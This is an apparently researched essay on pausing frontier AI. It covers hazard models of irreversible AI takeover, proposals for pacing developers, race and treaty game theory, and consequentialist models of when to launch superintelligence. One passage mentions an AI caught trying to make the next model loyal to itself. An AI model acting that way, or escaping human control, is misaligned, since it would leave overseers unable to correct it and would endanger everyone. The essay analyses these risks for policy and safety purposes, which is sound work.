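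The correction is trivial for small risks but not for large ones. A 75 per cent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Halving that hazard leaves a risk of 50 per cent, whereas halving the risk itself would give 37.5 per cent.

### Four proposals for slowing down

Gan's paper tests ideas from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the AI employees' statement of July 2026, suggests four rules that the US government could impose on American companies.

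1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. In the simplest version, companies must spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work on capabilities, so companies would have to publish what they did with the safety share. A company has little reason to improve its models in public, where competitors can copy the results.
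3. A lag on the models that companies use for AI research. They might, for example, use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the company would have to keep it below a threshold such as a 1 per cent existential risk per month.

The group treats the pause as a stopgap. It considers the risk limit the best of the four if assessors do their job well, though it expects companies to pressure them to give low estimates. It also admits that the limit is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

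In the group's worked example, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the risk limit lowers this to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Someone with no say in the decision might be relieved by the reduction but still appalled that the target is so high.

### A model of learning and delay

Gan's model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The modeled catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

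The developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 per cent, and the full gain in capability takes 18 months. Total computing power doubles every six months, whatever the developer does. Better models also speed up the research that produces their successors, so the second half of that gain takes only about three months. Three quarters of the danger falls in those three months.

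Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that protects people from the current model and from every later one. The hazard at any moment is

hazard per month = (h + k × capability gained per month) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Safety research has diminishing returns. Moving all compute into it multiplies its usual share by 20 but makes knowledge grow only about 2.7 times as fast.

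A regulator in this model wants to guarantee limits on both hazard and delay. Gan caps the hazard at 4.9 per cent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might take the lead if the delay were longer.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan calculates that without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to halve nearly six times. If all compute went to safety and research were as productive as Gan's central estimate, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12.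 But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the central estimate, 30 months are too few, and no rule can keep both promises.

Gan then constructs a policy that can keep them, called learn-then-replay. For 12 months the developer stops improving its models and devotes all its compute to safety research. After that it follows the full-speed path exactly one year late. By this time its compute has quadrupled, so 12.5 per cent of it can do the work that originally took 50 per cent. The rest goes to safety research.

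This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the central estimate. At that lower bound, it leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent for full-speed development at the central estimate. The policy forgoes 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. This share is small because the services are worth far more in the later years, but customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, which would be hard on anyone who had come to depend on the models.

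Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce customers' losses from keeping the promises. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the central estimate, 7.5 months of learning followed by a less demanding replay would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1 per cent of five-year value, and the risk would still be about 8 per cent, now calculated using Gan's assumption about how well safety research works.

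These figures are estimates or assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year of permitted delay come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, which the group offered as an example while stressing its uncertainty. Gan also took the group's 40 per cent figure for a well-run risk limit and assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same reduction. The central estimate of research productivity comes from that assumption. The benefit of a pause is therefore partly an input to the calculation, so the results are not independent evidence that pauses work.

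Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave much lower median estimates of the danger, between 5 and 10 per cent. Lower estimates don't change the productivity requirements as long as the ceiling falls in proportion. This model also omits the rival and uses the 12-month limit on delay as a substitute.

### Pauses that teach nothing

Suppose researchers learn nothing useful during a pause and the developer's compute stays constant. The developer then resumes where it stopped and takes the same path at the same speed. The only change is that people have spent longer exposed to the current model. With a state hazard of 1 per cent a month, a two-month pause adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, with no offsetting reduction.

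Growing compute can reverse this result. A developer that returns with more compute passes through the later, more dangerous levels of capability faster, so people spend less time exposed to each. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, during which nobody learns anything, adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard during the wait but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. The risk of catastrophe falls by almost five percentage points.

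A pause removes about the same amount of risk whenever it begins, but the risk it adds during the wait rises with the capability of the model in use. For a 12-month pause, the two amounts are equal if it begins at month 12.8 of the scenario. An empty pause that starts later adds more risk than it removes, because the world spends a year exposed to a model that is already dangerous.

A pause can begin later if safety research continues during it. If the growth of compute is ignored, an extra month of delay stops being worthwhile at month 14.8 when all compute goes to customers, and at month 16.7 when the freed research compute goes to safety. To use these dates, a government would have to recognise how far through the scenario it was while capability was rising very quickly.

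The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for late in development, when AI models are more dangerous but can also help with safety research and government. Gan finds that waiting can be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive and earlier knowledge goes out of date. When research productivity triples over the period and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Even then, waiting lowers the risk by only about three percentage points compared with pausing at once. If early knowledge keeps its value, pausing at the beginning is better.

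### Catch-up when work resumes

Opponents of a pause have worried since 2023 that AI might improve in a sudden jump when the pause ends. A pause in training would probably not stop companies from making and buying chips, so developers would resume training with far more compute than they had ever used. Developers learn to control each generation of models partly by studying the faults of the last, and a jump would leave them little time to do so. Safety researchers would have spent the pause testing their ideas on old models, and some of the less cautious researchers might have moved to countries that had not paused.

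The likely size of the jump depends on whether the estimate counts only better chips or also rising spending. The 2023 argument assumed that the performance of chips for their price doubles every two and a half years, so the same money would buy about a third more compute after a one-year pause. But companies also spend more each year, and in Gan's scenario total compute quadruples in a year. A developer that paused for 12 months at the start and then resumed at full speed would reach the end only 5.2 months late, because catch-up would erase more than half of the delay.

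This same catch-up allows an empty pause to lower risk in Gan's model, so he and the opponents of a pause draw opposite conclusions from it. They differ over whether haste makes each step more dangerous. In the model, step hazard depends only on how much capability a developer gains. If hurried developers skip tests or misread warnings, the same gain could be much more dangerous after a pause than before it. Gan acknowledges that catch-up could then add risk. The assumption that speed does not matter is convenient but doubtful, because the process depends on people noticing and repairing mistakes.

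A developer could also choose not to catch up. Under the replay policy, it uses the extra compute for safety and keeps capability advancing at its original pace. This would take discipline, because the developer would be devoting an eighth of its compute to capability research when it was free to use half. Competing companies would probably need a common rule before they could all do this.

The problem grows with the length of the pause. At the scenario's rate, compute would have risen by about 4 per cent during OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September 2026. The AI Futures Project worries mainly about international agreements that last for years, and considers the problem much less important for a short domestic slowdown. It compares the unused compute to dry tinder, and its own treaty plan would leave each side able to destroy the other's compute.

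For people outside the companies, the timing of progress matters as well as the total amount. When a new model can find flaws in a hospital's systems, the hospital may need several months to fix them. A year-long pause helps if the hospital uses the time, but several stronger models might then arrive in quick succession. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, because society would suddenly face accumulated progress to which it had not adapted.

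### Rivals who keep going

Developers have a reason to hurry even when they know hurrying is dangerous. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company gains from reaching a milestone first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the paper's calculations, three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. By the same calculations, the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the companies down, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

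If the leading country's companies stop and another country's continue, the leader has limited time before the other catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods, and it would have less to learn from once the Americans stopped.

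A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds the rival to the model as a follower country six months behind the leader. The follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. The table gives the resulting risk of a global catastrophe.

| What the countries do | Risk of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80 per cent |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29 per cent |
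| Both pause for 12 months | 27 per cent |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7 per cent |
| The leader alone slows down whenever its monthly hazard reaches a ceiling | 97 per cent |
| The leader alone limits itself to older models for AI research | 87 per cent |

Pausing alone does nearly as well as pausing together because the leader restarts just as the follower is about to overtake it. The result also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by some defensive intervention. If each country instead continues until it finishes, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a risk of 79 per cent rather than 7. The low figures deserve little confidence because they depend so heavily on this assumption.

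The rules in the last two rows clearly move risk instead of reducing it. If we ignore the follower, the ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own development from 75 to 65 per cent, and the restriction to older models lowers it to 68. A government that examined only its own companies would call either rule a success. But both rules slow the leader at a late stage, when models are most dangerous, and a less careful follower can then catch up. People everywhere, including in the leader's own country, end up in more danger than if both countries had raced.

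An agreement that both countries keep avoids this, but it becomes harder to protect over time. Capability stays frozen while compute keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's example, after month 18.9 the monitoring needed to deter such cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. That date rests on invented values for each country, and cheaper inspections would make it later.

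### When stopping is the best reply

A country might choose not to race if its rival did too, though people often assume that each would race whatever the other did. In Carlsmith's simple example, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the world that follows is some compromise between the two countries' aims.

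To find each side's best reply, suppose you value extinction at 0, a surviving world led by your country at 1, one led by your rival at less than 1, and a shared one at some amount m.

If the rival is going to rush, you do better to rush too. Getting there first gives you a 50 per cent chance of a world worth 1, for an expected value of 0.5. Letting the rival win gives you a 40 per cent chance of a world worth less than 1, for an expected value below 0.4.

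Now suppose the rival holds back. Rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 × m. Holding back is therefore better if m is more than about 0.56, meaning that you value a shared world more than about 56 per cent as highly as one your own country leads. A rival that accepted the same odds would have a lower threshold, about 0.44, and so a stronger reason to stop, because its own attempt is more dangerous.

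If both countries meet their thresholds, mutual restraint is stable because neither gains by breaking it, but mutual racing can be stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing even when the other has stopped. Expectations matter in a stag hunt, as Carlsmith points out, so a government that insists its rival will never stop may make the rival less likely to stop.

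Gan's model of an agreement assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country values survival at 1 and sole control of the future at a further 4. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause and 20 per cent if one advances alone. After costs, a country gets 3.2 from breaking the agreement if the other doesn't respond, and 2.5 from keeping it. If we replace the 20 per cent with Carlsmith's 50 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth only 1.7, so a country should keep it even if nobody is watching. Gan and Carlsmith therefore need not disagree much about how greedy governments are, since much of the difference comes from how dangerous they think it is to win.

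Carlsmith notes that a leader who does not believe in the danger will rush regardless, and may see no reason to sign an agreement. But if two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, it might be best to hold back even while the rival rushes.

All these calculations use the two governments' values, but someone in a third country may not care much which of them leads. For her, the three outcomes are a 90, 50 or 40 per cent chance that humanity survives. A government that valued a shared world half as much as its own victory would rush if its rival had stopped, raising the risk of extinction she faces by 40 percentage points for a victory that might be of no use to her.

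### Pausing alone

A developer or country that pauses alone may be doing what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", in which case it can spend several months on safety and still be ahead at the end. Or it may be "dropping out of the race", in which case it accepts that others will overtake it, and its pause does not remove whatever danger they create.

Companies have become reluctant to commit to the second course. Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause the following year.

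A serious argument against stopping alone is that the more careful company's customers, investors and best researchers may go to a less careful one, which could leave outsiders worse off. In Carlsmith's example, people face a 60 per cent risk if the more dangerous country wins and 50 per cent if the other does. But companies are poor judges of whether they are the careful ones, and each can make this argument about the others. If every company relaxes its safety rules when a competitor does, the least careful company in effect sets the standard for all of them.

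Carlsmith gives several reasons why a developer might drop out anyway. It might want to reduce the pressure on others to race, or to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would adopt. It might also refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to do it. This last reason may be a good moral one, but acting on it would not make outsiders safer. A developer that drops out can help outsiders in a more practical way by publishing safety research, provided that its former rivals use it.

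### Models left in use

The models already in use are the most predictable source of danger during a pause. In Gan's scenario they add little at the beginning, when the state hazard is about 0.2 per cent a month. By the end it would be 282 per cent a month without any safety knowledge. (A hazard rate can exceed 100 per cent because it is a rate, not a probability. At that rate, catastrophe would be likely within a couple of weeks.)

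State hazard in the model depends on how capable the AI is and how much safety knowledge has accumulated, but not on how many people use the AI. The simplest version of the pause makes companies devote all their compute to customers. With the shares in Gan's scenario, that would more than double the compute available for running existing AI models. More use would presumably give criminals more opportunities and put AI models in charge of more things that could go wrong, but the calculation counts no extra danger from this. It also leaves out ordinary misuse, because the only catastrophe it covers is a loss of control.

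Some of this extra use would protect people. Hospitals and banks could use existing models to find and fix flaws in their software. Developers also learn about a model's faults by observing it in use, and Gan assumes that safety knowledge continues to grow at half its usual rate even when no compute goes to safety research. Who gains and who loses would depend a good deal on which customers received the extra capacity.

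The AI Futures Project argues that if a company catches its AI trying to make the next model loyal to the current one, slowing down would help, but the company should take the faulty model out of use. A pause that covers only training would not remove it. Under the group's third proposal, a company would release a model to the public before using it for its own AI research. The group thinks this would help society respond, which may be right, but the public would be exposed to each model before its developer relied on it for research.

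### How the risk is spread

Gan divides the global risk only by where a catastrophe begins. At the constant pace of research he finds best for a leader facing a racing follower, the risk is 57 per cent, with 24 points coming from the leader's models and 33 from the follower's. A government can use this split to see whose development to worry about, but not to see who would be harmed, a question that hardly arises if a catastrophe overwhelms everyone.

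The question does arise for the smaller harms that a pause can leave or create, such as cyberattacks and delayed treatments. The models omit these harms or include them in the value of lost services, which they add up across all customers. This total counts a patient's loss of a diagnostic tool and a firm's loss of a marketing tool by the value of each service. Gan reports the loss of services alongside the risk of catastrophe and does not try to convert one into the other, so readers still have to decide how much of either to accept, and on whose behalf.

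Suppose that two pauses are equally good at preventing a global catastrophe, and that each can be expected to cause 8,000 deaths in other ways. One adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of the world's 8 billion people. The other adds a one-in-ten risk for each of 80,000 patients and none for anyone else. Most people would hardly notice the first risk among the ordinary dangers of a week, but each of the patients would have good reason to ask why they were the ones who had to bear the second.

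## How do consequentialists weigh a pause?

A consequentialist judges a pause by its expected results for everyone it affects. The simplest method is to add up expected deaths, counting each one equally. A pause that kills 8,000 people scattered across the world is then exactly as bad as one that kills 8,000 out of 80,000 patients. The method also gives a very clear verdict on the hypothetical six-month pause, though perhaps that clarity is a reason to distrust the verdict.

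### The sum in the invented case

The pause lowers each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by half a percentage point, which averts 40 million expected deaths across 8 billion people. The delayed treatment raises ten million patients' risk of dying by 0.8 percentage points, which causes 80,000 expected deaths, so the pause averts 500 times as many expected deaths as it causes.

The figure of 40 million lives saved is an average across possible outcomes. In 199 cases out of 200, the pause makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, and the patients still die. In the remaining case, it saves everyone. A consequentialist accepts a near-certain loss for a small chance of preventing a far greater one, much as a town pays for flood defences that it may never need.

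The comparison is lopsided because the catastrophe would kill everybody. Each 0.001 percentage points of risk represents 80,000 expected deaths, so the pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by just that much. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so in practice the patients' deaths cannot affect the conclusion, which depends on whether the pause lowers or raises the risk of catastrophe. Some of the slowdowns in Gan's models raised it. If the risk rose from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent, the pause would cause 8 million expected deaths in addition to the patients'.

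Suppose two advisers agree that a pause will change the risk by half a percentage point, but are unsure in which direction. One is 51 per cent confident that the risk will fall, and the other is 49 per cent confident. Although their estimates are almost the same, the first should conclude that the pause would save about 720,000 lives on balance and recommend it, while the second should conclude that it would lose about 880,000 and advise against it.

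The invented case may also understate the harm of delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 31 million in six months. Suppose superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would soon prevent all these deaths, and the pause delayed it by the full six months. The pause would then have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.39 percentage points to break even, nearly 400 times as much as before. The invented pause would still exceed that threshold, but only narrowly.

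### People who might never be born

These sums count only people alive today. On an impersonal view, the lives of people in later centuries count too, even though a catastrophe now would prevent them from ever existing. Bostrom took this view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. As he now summarises the paper, even a very long delay in technology can in theory be the best choice if it lowers existential risk, the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin.

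If humanity could flourish for a billion years, raising the probability of reaching that future by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it. A six-month pause gives up half a year, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than one in two billion.

Bostrom drew a similar conclusion in 2013, writing that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point has at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls this claim with unease. On such figures the ten million patients become negligible, as does almost any other harm that a pause could do to people now alive. The result also depends even more heavily on one estimate, because a pause that slightly raised the risk of extinction would do far more harm than anything counted in the earlier calculation.

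The impersonal view also assumes that humanity's future would be good. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen examines whether it would be, and takes seriously the suffering that people inflict on animals and might one day inflict on artificial minds. Someone who doubts that the future would be good overall has much less reason to value a pause for its effect on future generations.

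### The 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom's 2026 paper sets future generations aside. It takes the person-affecting view and finds that people alive today have good reason to accept a high risk from superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. (Whether the patients have consented is a separate matter.)

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today can expect to live about 40 more years, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

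If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, about 97 per cent. The threshold is so high because the successful outcome is 35 times as long as the life people risk. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

The model shows only that life expectancy rises, on the stated assumptions, at any risk below the threshold. In discussion of the paper, Bostrom has called it highly misleading to read this as a claim that a 97 per cent chance of extinction is acceptable. The model also leaves out the option of waiting, which is the one that matters for a pause.

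### How long to wait

In the next model, people choose when to launch. Until then, each person has a constant yearly chance of dying, m₀, equal to 1/40 or 2.5 per cent. After a successful launch this drops to m₁, or 1/1,400. The risk that the launch kills everyone begins at p₀, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. If the launch comes after t years, people's expected remaining life is

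E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time that people can expect to live during the wait. The rest is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

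People should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). After that, a little more research removes too little danger to make up for the chance of dying before the launch. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the level is 18.6 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start die in the meantime.

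The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
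| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when research reduces risk at an intermediate rate. People gain little by waiting if research achieves almost nothing, and they need not wait long if it works very quickly. With an initial risk of 80 per cent, the formula gives a wait of nearly 20 years when research removes 3 per cent of the risk a year, longer than at either 1 or 10 per cent.

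The constant 2.5 per cent annual death rate probably makes short waits look more harmful than they are. Applied to 8 billion people, it implies 200 million deaths a year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the population. Most people alive today are not close to death, so fewer of them would die during a year's delay than the model implies. With the lower rate and research that removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, launching today is better than waiting a little longer only if the risk is below about 6 per cent, rather than 18.6 per cent.

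The choice between person-affecting and impersonal views matters more than this correction. On an impersonal view, the danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first, and ordinary deaths hardly count against the delay. Binder (2021) calculates the best wait on this basis in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If AI risk started at 20 per cent, research removed 10 per cent of it a year, and the danger from other sources were 0.1 per cent a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the best wait would be 29 years. In Bostrom's model, the best wait for the same AI risk is eight months.

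Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worries that decision-makers who care mainly about their own survival have reason to accept more risk than is good for humanity, and that better safety techniques may encourage them to launch sooner. Safety research during a pause could therefore do less good than it seems, depending on who decides when the pause ends.

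### Discounting and better lives

Many people value a year of life in the distant future less than next year, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life expectancy is then worth less than twice the shorter one, so the highest risk of death at which launching immediately is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

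Discounting also lengthens the best wait. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and research removing 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and research removing 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

Better lives after the launch, however, are a reason to launch sooner. If a year of life then is twice as good as a year now, people who discount at 3 per cent should launch at once in the 20 per cent case. Bostrom points out that if the improvement is large enough, discounting itself becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people do not want to wait for something so much better.

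He also allows for people who value the next ten years more than ten years added to the end of a very long life, which makes them slightly more cautious. With the other adjustments in place, the best wait in the 20 per cent case is 1.1 years, after which everyone still has a 17.9 per cent chance of dying from the launch. Most people would want much more confidence in the assumptions before accepting that risk.

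### Pausing late

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the system that worries them. Bostrom supposes that once superintelligence is ready to launch, research reduces risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about 3.6 months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. If the system is ready today and the third-stage rate is 5 per cent, the best pause in his model is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent.

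The assumed rates of progress drop on exactly these dates. The model therefore supports the general rule of pausing while research is going quickly and ending the pause when it slows. It is not evidence that the quick period would last 3.6 months, or happen at all.

The model also implies that people should often hurry to reach the start of the quick period. If superintelligence would otherwise be ready in ten years, and the present risk is 20 per cent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 8.7 years ahead of that schedule. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A consequentialist who accepts it would have little enthusiasm for a pause today, while the most capable models are still some way short of superintelligence. Gan's case for an early pause, by contrast, assumes that early safety knowledge keeps its value.

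In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they have removed another fifth of the risk. The chance that it fails a test equals the risk at that moment. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't distinguish a fairly dangerous one from a safe one. Even these weak tests improve the expected outcome, because the pause can end early after several passes and continue after several failures. This favours ending a pause when a condition is met instead of on a set date, provided that the people in charge will act on a failed test.

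### Growth against extinction

Economists study a similar trade-off between income and survival. Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper by Charles Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which a utilitarian planner wants to maximise total well-being. The planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people grow richer.

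Suppose that AI alone raises consumption, by 10 per cent a year, and that the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a permanent 10 per cent rise in consumption is worth more than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. That holds while a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose this ratio starts at six. It rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more.

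If every doubling of income brings the same increase in well-being, the ratio takes 40 years to reach ten, by which time the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If a 10 per cent rise in income matters only half as much once income has doubled, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 per cent. The answer depends on how much people would enjoy incomes that nobody has yet had, which they cannot say with any confidence.

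According to Bostrom, Jones finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because the planner is then trading lives against lives and the falling value of money no longer limits how much risk is worth taking. Bostrom also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that growth can make people safer in the long run. A society may be advanced enough to build dangerous technologies before it is rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and faster growth gets it through that period sooner.

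In these models, rich people have more reason for caution than poor people. A pause that seems sensible to a well-off voter in California may seem too long to someone in a poor country, for whom higher income matters more. They can reasonably disagree because their interests differ, even if neither is mistaken about the risk.

### Objections to Bostrom

Häggström objects that the 2026 paper leaves out most of what people care about. It counts only people who exist now, which is a strange choice for a philosopher who did so much to draw attention to future generations. It also measures well-being and mostly ignores preferences. Häggström expects that an ordinary person would not accept a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and might find the offer absurd.

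In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that existing people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives can favor either a later or an earlier launch. A grandmother may want a later one for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. This is a fair reply about relatives, but it does not cover the wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom accepts that this wish would need a separate analysis, which he has put off.

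Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is useful to work out each part separately. Another participant objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already act on a narrower basis than his, since they give little weight to people in other countries, let alone to people in future millennia. That description of governments is hard to dispute, but it does not show that their narrow basis is a good one.

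Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse. If anyone attacks the paper's advice, Bostrom can say he was only exploring an assumption. The paper does state that its analysis implies no particular policy. Kulveit predicted that people would still quote it in favour of acceleration, and Bostrom admitted this was plausible.

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom notes that the risk in the model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch, which raises a question of distribution. Under the model, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then count as worthwhile. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, although life expectancy beforehand would be the same as with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone.

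Bostrom replies to this comparison that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the results are the same. He adds that the certain deaths would leave people with radically unequal lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. Both replies are reasonable, but they appeal to moral considerations that his formula leaves out, so a consequentialist who counts only life expectancy cannot use either.

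The models also assume that a successful launch benefits everyone. Suppose instead that one person in ten gets the 1,400 years and the rest go on as before. Average life expectancy is then 176 years, and the threshold for launching is still 77 per cent. But the nine in ten who gain nothing would lose by accepting any risk. Bostrom leaves the division of benefits between countries and individuals outside the paper's scope. For third parties, who may have little share in the rewards, that division could easily matter more than the timing.

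### What a time limit changes

A pause does more harm the longer it lasts, while each extra month will probably add less safety as researchers solve the easier problems. The table applies Bostrom's assumed rates of safety progress for the period after superintelligence is ready, including 5 per cent a year in the third stage, to the 2 per cent risk in the invented case. The last column gives deaths from all causes, so it equals the deaths caused by delay only if superintelligence would have prevented all of them.

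| Part of the pause | Share of remaining risk removed | Expected deaths averted | Deaths from all causes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 30% | 48 million | 19 million |
| Next year | 25% | 28 million | 62 million |
| Next five years | 23% | 19 million | 310 million |

On these figures, the pause should end after 3.6 months. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, pausing for the following year would be worthwhile too, because it would avert 28 million expected deaths while allowing about 6 million that superintelligence would have prevented. Pausing for the next five years would still lead to more deaths than it averted. If future generations were also counted, removing even a little more risk would justify a much longer delay.

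The harm from a pause depends on its length, but some critics describe it as if the pause had no end. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, because pausing AI would also threaten progress in most other technologies. This is a strong argument against a pause that lasts a generation. But if new work on electricity had stopped for only six months in 1880 and existing lamps had stayed in use, few people would have noticed the difference by 1900.

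### Pauses that do harm

A pause can have drawbacks other than delay, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with less openness and more interest in weapons. A government might build a system of control to enforce the pause and keep it afterwards for other purposes. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, so his list is useful for checking a proposed pause but not enough to decide whether it is worthwhile.

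The risks depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to give up some of its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if a general political movement against AI brought it about. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody could continue the work. He is more favourable to a short suspension of large training runs that the United States and China agree on, with inspectors to confirm that the biggest computing centres are idle.

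### Would a temporary pause end?

Bostrom describes two ways a temporary pause could go on indefinitely. One is procrastination. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water puts it off for a minute, then does the same a minute later. A government could do this each time a restart date arrived, because the danger of restarting would be immediate and the benefits would come later.

Politicians and officials could keep extending a pause without being irrational. They are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they can wait decades for better medicine, unlike the people who need it soonest. By the time those decades have passed, younger officials will have replaced them and can wait as well.

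There are good reasons to doubt that every pause would become indefinite. Bostrom himself expects competition to prevent indefinite delay in most cases, and worries mainly about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. OpenAI's halts in 2026 ended within weeks, and Anthropic resumed most of its halted work within weeks too. But a company losing ground to its rivals has a strong incentive to restart, so these cases are weak evidence of how a pause under a treaty would end.

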